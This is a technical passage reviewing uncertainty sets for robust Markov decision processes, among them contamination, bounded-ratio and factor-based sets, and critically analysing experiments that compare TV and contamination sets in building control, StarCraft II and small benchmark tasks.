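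Shared causes can still make a rectangular set smaller. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* reports that using data from all transitions jointly can give substantially tighter intervals for each one. Suppose 100 states share one slip probability and the designer has 100 samples from each. The pooled estimate uses 10,000 samples, so its typical error is a tenth of the error of an estimate from one state. The adversary may still choose a different slip probability in every state, but from a much narrower range.

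### Contamination confined to neighbors

Hwang and Hong's neighbor-restricted set rules out distant jumps by sending contaminated transitions only to states that some action can reach in the nominal model. It fits an attacker who takes over the agent's controls on a fraction ρ of steps, because any action the attacker chooses leads to a neighbor. It does not solve the problem of drift, because each nominal outcome keeps at least 1−ρ of its nominal probability.

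Hwang and Hong learn the neighbors during training by starting with an empty list for each state and adding every next state they observe. They prove a sample bound of the same order as for ordinary robust Q-learning, but they assume that each list already includes the state's worst neighbor. If that neighbor has a nominal probability of 0.001 under every action, it has about a 37% chance of still being missing after 1,000 visits to the state. The lists also need a lot of memory, up to one entry for every pair of states.

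For large problems, a second, pessimistic agent that learns to maximize cost replaces the lists. At each step, it takes its own action from the same state as the main agent. The main agent's update then uses the value of the state the pessimistic agent reaches instead of the lowest neighbor value. This works with neural networks and continuous states.

The replacement is inexact when transitions are random, because the pessimistic agent picks an action and not the next state. Suppose its action at the bend leads to a crash with probability 0.3 and a normal exit with probability 0.7. The action's average value is 4.2, while a crash is worth 0. With a nominal mean of 6 and ρ = 0.1, the estimated worst case is 5.82, but the true worst case over the neighbor-restricted set is 5.4. The learned value may therefore be too high to be a lower bound for the whole set, though it better fits an attacker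 who can only choose actions.

### Bounded-ratio sets

The bounded-ratio set around P0 contains every distribution Q that satisfies Q(s′) ≤ P0(s′)/(1−ρ) for all s′. Multiplying by 1−ρ gives P0(s′) ≥ (1−ρ)Q(s′), which is the condition for P0 to belong to the contamination set around Q. Q is therefore in the bounded-ratio set around P0 exactly when P0 is in the contamination set around Q.

The bounded-ratio set is the right one when the faults are in the training data. Suppose a broken sensor corrupted 5% of the transitions in a vehicle's logs, and the deployed vehicle has a working sensor. The nominal model is then a mixture of 95% true distribution and 5% errors, so the bounded-ratio set contains the true distribution at ρ = 0.05. The contamination set around the nominal model needs a radius of 1 to contain it if the corrupted records include an impossible transition, because that transition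 has positive probability under the nominal model and zero probability under the true distribution.

The Gaussian results also reverse for the bounded-ratio set. A 10% narrower spread fits at ρ = 0.1, but a 10% wider spread does not fit at any radius below 1. A pure drift fits neither this set nor the contamination set. At the bend, the speed limiter that turns fast exits into normal ones raises the probability of a normal exit from 0.7 to 0.8, a ratio of 8/7. The bounded-ratio set contains this change at ρ = 0.125, close to the TV radius of 0.1.

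With Lu and colleagues' algorithm, an agent can learn a policy for this set from ordinary interaction with the simulator. But the set doesn't protect against failures that have zero probability in the simulator. At ρ = 0.1, the crash still has probability zero, and the worst-case expectation at the bend is 5.56.

### Sets built on shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément propose building all transitions from a small number r of next-state distributions, which they call factors. For each state and action, fixed and known weights determine the mixture:

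P(s′|s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) w_i(s′)

Here w_i is the i-th factor and u_i(s,a) is its weight. The adversary picks each factor independently from that factor's own uncertainty set. The resulting set of models is called r-rectangular.

Suppose a patient's next state is well, ill or dead, with values 10, 5 and 0. A recovery factor gives probability 0.8 to well and 0.2 to ill. A progression factor gives 0.8 to ill and 0.2 to dead. A mild case puts weight 0.9 on recovery and 0.1 on progression, and a severe case puts 0.3 and 0.7. With a TV radius of 0.1, the worst-case expectations are:

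| What is uncertain | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Each state's transitions separately | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Both factors | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Progression factor only | 8.45 | 5.15 |

Moving the uncertainty to both factors helps only a little. The larger gain comes from knowing that recovery is reliable and progression is not. The mild case then loses 0.05 and the severe case 0.35, because they depend on progression to different degrees. Contamination with the same radius for every factor would give no gain, because each factor's contaminated share would go to the lowest-value state, which yields the ordinary contamination formula.

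If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, planning with factors is no harder than ordinary robust planning. The planner treats each factor as an extra intermediate state. The agent's action leads to factor i with the known probability u_i(s,a), and the adversary then chooses the next-state distribution for that factor.

Goyal and Grand-Clément attribute the lower pessimism to modeling the dependence between states. In tests on two problems, their policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than one based on an s-rectangular set. A later result in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests a different explanation. Under the same condition on rewards, letting the adversary choose the factors separately for every state and action does not change the robust values or the optimal deterministic policies. The worst progression factor has the lowest expected value and is the same for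 mild and severe cases. The improvement must therefore come from smaller sets at each state, not from the dependence between states.

Factor sets cannot capture the steady wind for the same reason. A wind that endangers the vehicle on one stretch protects it on the other, but an r-rectangular set cannot require one factor to improve when another gets worse. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* notes that shared hidden causes generally produce sets that are not r-rectangular.

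When the reward does depend on the next state, as with the storage costs in Lu and colleagues' shop, the links matter. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard in general, even with a single factor. It also gives a two-state example in which the agent bets on the next state, drawn each time from the same unknown distribution. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a total of −3.33, while a policy that watches one draw and bets accordingly guarantees −2.66.

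*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the approach to sets that link transitions in only some of the states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that these sets also have the same worst cases as suitable rectangular sets when rewards do not depend on the next state. It suggests that working directly with rectangular sets may be easier.

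Factors remain useful for large problems. Lu and colleagues mention several papers from 2024 on d-rectangular sets, where the weights are d known features of each state and action. The worst-case expectation is a weighted sum of d numbers, one for each factor. With 10,000 state-action pairs and 20 features, each pass of value iteration requires solving 20 worst-case problems instead of 10,000.

The designer has to supply factors and weights that describe the nominal model well. Goyal and Grand-Clément obtain them with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of probabilities by combining a few nonnegative patterns. A deterministic simulator allows little sharing of factors because it needs a separate one for every distinct next state. A small number of factors can't describe friction either, because moving one centimeter further than planned leads to a different next state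 from every starting point.

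## Experiments that compare the sets

Qu and colleagues trained teams of agents with both sets on the same task, controlling the temperature of a building. The TV set gave a higher average return than the ρ-contamination set in all six comparisons they report numbers for. However, the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, and they may come from the learning algorithms rather than the sets.

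### The building-control task

A separate agent controls each zone of the building. Every five minutes, it picks a number between −1 and 1 that sets the heating supplied to its zone. The agent observes its zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunlight and occupants. It does not observe the other zones and cannot communicate with their agents.

All agents share one reward:

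r = −(1−β)‖a‖ − β‖T_target − T‖

Here a is the vector of the agents' actions, T is the vector of zone temperatures, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The weight β balances energy use against comfort. The highest possible reward is zero, which occurs when every zone is at its target temperature and no agent is heating or cooling.

The robust agents train in Tucson's climate on days 1 to 200. Qu and colleagues then test them under three kinds of shift:

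- The climate test uses the same days in Tucson and five other cities.
- The seasonal test uses days 400 to 600 in Tucson.
- The combined test uses days 400 to 600 in New York, the city whose climate differs most from Tucson's.

The seasonal shift may be mild. If the days are consecutive calendar days, day 400 falls on the same date as day 35, and more than 80% of the test period covers the same time of year as training.

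### Splitting a team's value among its agents

Ten agents with five settings each have almost ten million joint actions, too many to compare one by one. Value factorization avoids this search by learning a separate value for each agent's own actions. It does so in such a way that the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action. Qu and colleagues use three versions:

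- VDN adds up the agents' values.
- QMIX combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises.
- QTRAN learns the joint value separately. It trains the sum of the agents' values, plus a correction that depends on the state, to equal the joint value at the best joint action and not to fall below it elsewhere.

Robustness makes it harder for agents that choose their own actions to coordinate, because the worst model for one agent may not be the worst for the team. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions each and two possible models. The worst-case team value is 0.7 if both agents take action 1 or both take action 2. If each agent instead maximizes its own worst-case value, the first takes action 2 and the second takes action 1, and the worst-case team value falls to 0.6.

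One solution is to calculate every agent's values under the same model, the one that is worst for the team's best robust joint action. The agents' individual choices then provably form a best robust joint action for each of the three versions, if that version can represent the team's value in this model.

The algorithms for the two uncertainty sets differ only in the training target. The contamination target multiplies the discount factor by 1−ρ, while the TV target uses the dual formula, with a second neural network that learns the threshold η. Both targets assume a fail state, so they set min V to zero.

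### Returns after the shift

Qu and colleagues compare the robust agents with non-robust versions of the same three methods and with GroupDR (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents on an estimate of the worst reward across several environments. GroupDR trains on the five climates other than New York's.

The table gives average returns and standard errors over five training runs. Qu and colleagues rescale the returns so that 1 is a perfect day and 0 is a return of −9,000.

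| Test | Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | Non-robust | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| Seasonal | GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| Seasonal | TV | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| Seasonal | ρ-contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |
| Combined | Non-robust | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
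| Combined | GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Combined | TV | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Combined | ρ-contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

TV leads contamination by 0.005 to 0.036 in the seasonal test and by 0.020 to 0.076 in the combined test. The clearest gap is for VDN in the seasonal test, at 0.029, or about 1.9 times its standard error. With five runs on each side, a gap must be about 2.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the six gaps is significant on its own.

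TV's lead in all six comparisons is somewhat better evidence. If the sets were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen with probability 1/64. But training is the same for both tests, so both may have been run on the same trained agents. In that case there are only about three independent comparisons, and the probability is closer to 1/8.

Contamination falls below the non-robust baseline once, with VDN in the seasonal test (0.869 against 0.877), and this difference is also within the error. It falls below GroupDR with VDN in the combined test, where TV leads GroupDR by only 0.003. TV has a higher mean than both baselines in every case.

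Qu and colleagues report a gain of 10–40% over non-robust training in the combined test. That range is about right for TV, but the gain for contamination is only 4–5% with QMIX and QTRAN. The percentages also depend on the scale's zero point. Compared with non-robust training, TV reduces total cost by 33% with VDN, 8% with QMIX and 23% with QTRAN.

The factorization method matters at least as much as the uncertainty set. In the combined test, non-robust QTRAN scores 0.654, higher than either robust version of VDN or QMIX.

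For the climate test, Qu and colleagues plot the returns and report that their robust agents consistently outperform both baselines. They also used two of the test cities, Tampa and Honolulu, to choose ρ. They report that robust training sometimes improves returns even in Tucson, and suggest that it reduces errors caused by the agents' limited observations. A robust policy cannot beat the best nominal policy in the nominal environment, so non-robust training must have failed to find the best policy in those cases.

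### Is the difference due to the sets?

Contamination only lowers the discount factor here, so comparing it with the non-robust baseline measures the effect of a smaller discount factor. Qu and colleagues selected ρ by validation but fixed the baseline's discount factor at about 0.997. If they had selected the baseline's discount factor by the same validation, the baseline would have become the contamination method.

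Comparing TV with contamination could show the effect of letting the adversary delete the best outcomes only if both sets used the same radius. Qu and colleagues do not state the radii for the building task. Even if the radii were equal, TV's lead might only mean that a more pessimistic method did better, and contamination with a larger radius might have performed as well.

The two worst cases may also differ little for the building, because the gap between them depends on how far the best outcomes, from which the TV adversary removes probability, exceed the mean. A physics model determines how heat moves through the building, so most of the randomness comes from the weather and the occupants. These usually change little in five minutes, so the possible next states probably have similar values.

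When the next state is deterministic and has value v, both targets should use (1−ρ)v for the future value. TV reaches this only if its second network learns η = v. Overestimating η by e lowers the estimate by ρe, and underestimating it by e lowers the estimate by (1−ρ)e. Errors in η could therefore make TV behave differently from contamination by adding pessimism that doesn't come from the uncertainty set.

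The training settings also limit the effect of a small radius. The agents calculate their targets from a frozen copy of the value networks, which they replace every 25,000 steps. Training lasts 172,800 steps (600 days of 288 steps), so they replace the copy only six times. Each replacement lets the values include rewards one step further ahead, so by the end of training the values cover about seven steps, or 35 minutes. At ρ = 0.01, contamination reduces the weight on the last of these seven rewards only from 0.98 to 0.92.

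### A fail state that would be the best state

The fail-state assumption does not fit the building's rewards as written. These rewards are never positive, so a state that gives zero reward forever would be the best state rather than the worst.

With a uniform radius, this does not change the optimal policy under contamination, but the learned value is no longer a lower bound. If every step gives a reward of −1 whatever the agents do, the true robust value is −288, but the contamination target with ρ = 0.01 gives about −74.

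TV has another problem, which is that Qu and colleagues' formula restricts η to nonnegative numbers. If all values are negative, the best η in that range is zero and the formula returns the nominal mean, so training would not be robust at all. The network they describe avoids this because it can output a negative η, which leaves the optimal policy correct. Adding a constant to every reward to make them all nonnegative would fix both problems.

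### Observation noise in StarCraft II

Qu and colleagues also tested contamination in a combat scenario from the video game StarCraft II, in which three allied units fight five enemies. During testing, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to the normalized enemy positions that each agent observes. They used VDN and QMIX and left out QTRAN, which had performed poorly on this benchmark in earlier work. They did not report TV results.

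Under this noise, the robust agents with small radii won significantly more often than the non-robust ones. As the radius ρ increased, the improvement in win rate grew and then shrank. Qu and colleagues explain that a small radius prepares the agents for the shift, while a large one makes them too conservative.

Another possible explanation is that the win rate peaked at the planning horizon that made learning easiest. Because of the equivalence with discounting, ordinary training over a range of discount factors would produce the same curve.

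The shift is also a poor match for both sets. The noise changes what the agents see but not how the units move or fight. Qu and colleagues define their sets over the agents' histories, which include observations, so the noise counts as a change in transition probabilities. But if the next enemy position is nearly certain without noise, the nominal model would produce almost none of the noisy observations. Both sets would then need a radius close to 1 to contain the shift, and the lower-bound guarantee would not apply at the small radii that worked best.

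### Tests from 2021 with contamination alone

Wang and Zou introduced robust Q-learning for contamination in 2021 and tested it on small standard problems, including FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes, and CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. During training, each transition had probability p of going to a state chosen uniformly at random. They then tested the policies without these random jumps.

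Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning generally earned much more than ordinary Q-learning. Its advantage grew when Wang and Zou raised p and ρ.

In these tests, the disturbance is present in training and disappears at deployment, which is the reverse of the shift that contamination describes. On the standard 16-cell FrozenLake grid, an action leads to at most three cells without random jumps. The jumps in training give positive probability to at least 13 others. Every environment in a contamination set with a radius below 1 keeps part of that probability, so the set cannot contain the deployed environment. The TV set contains it at ρ = p.

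The reason for the advantage is unclear. Rathnam and colleagues' theorem implies that uniform random jumps affect the optimal policy in the same way as a smaller discount factor. If the jumps occur in every state and the task never ends, ordinary Q-learning would eventually find the best policy for the undisturbed task with discount factor γ(1−p). Robust Q-learning would find the best policy for γ(1−p)(1−ρ), which is further from the original γ. The advantage may instead come from how fast each method learns or from how episodes end.

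Wang and Zou also compared their method with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. RARL trains a second agent as an adversary. In Wang and Zou's version, the adversary chooses the next state with probability ρ, and the two agents take turns learning, each while the other's policy stays fixed. The task was Taxi, in which an agent picks up and drops off passengers on a grid. In the test environment, each transition had probability p of going to the state with the lowest value.

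Robust Q-learning earned more reward than RARL and varied less between runs. This shift fits the contamination set if p is at most ρ. But both methods plan for the same set, so the result compares how they find the worst case. RARL's adversary must learn the worst state by trial and error, while robust Q-learning looks it up in its table of values.

### Five sets on the same problems

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues ran their average-reward algorithms with TV, contamination and three other sets on the same problems, including FrozenLake and a randomly generated problem with 30 states and 20 actions. At a radius of 0.4, the learned robust average reward approached the exact value for each set over 30 runs. These results show that the algorithms converge, but they can't be used to rank the sets because each set has its own exact value.

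They also compared robust learners with ordinary Q-learning when the test environment differed from the nominal model. In one problem, a robot with a low battery can search for empty cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Searching succeeds with probability 0.5 in the nominal model, and a failed search drains the battery. Ordinary Q-learning chose to search, while the robust learners chose to wait. The test scored each policy by its worst result over all success probabilities within x of 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning did better for small x, and the robust learners did better for large x.

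At a radius of 0.4, the TV set contains these shifts up to x = 0.4. The contamination set contains them only up to x = 0.2, because a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 already removes 40% of the probability of success.

The second problem was a warehouse that orders stock each month. In the nominal model, demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 16. The tests made two neighboring demand levels more likely. For a parameter b, the shifted distribution is a mixture that gives weight 1−b to the nominal distribution and weight b to an even split between those two levels, so the contamination set of radius 0.4 contains it whenever b is at most 0.4.

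Ordinary Q-learning still earned more than the robust learners when b was small. This is consistent with the lower-bound guarantee, which does not compare policies. The radius was also very large for long-run average reward, where contamination at ρ = 0.4 gives the same policy as a discount factor of 0.6, whose effective horizon is only 2.5 steps.

### An experiment that could separate the sets

None of these experiments compares the returns of TV and contamination policies at the same stated radius. None includes an ordinary learner whose discount factor matches the contamination radius, or reports whether the robust value was a lower bound on the return after the shift.

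A useful test would need random transitions with rare good outcomes, because the two sets lead to different policies there. For example, in the earlier choice between a sure value of 5 and a gamble with a mean of 5.15, a learner using the TV set takes the sure value at ρ = 0.1, while a learner using the contamination set and a matching ordinary learner both take the gamble.

The experiment would then measure each policy with and without the gamble's lucky outcome. If the outcome remains, the TV policy loses 0.15 by avoiding the gamble. If it disappears, so that the gamble always gives 4.5, the TV policy gains 0.5. The TV policy therefore has the higher average return if the lucky outcome disappears in more than about 23% of deployments.
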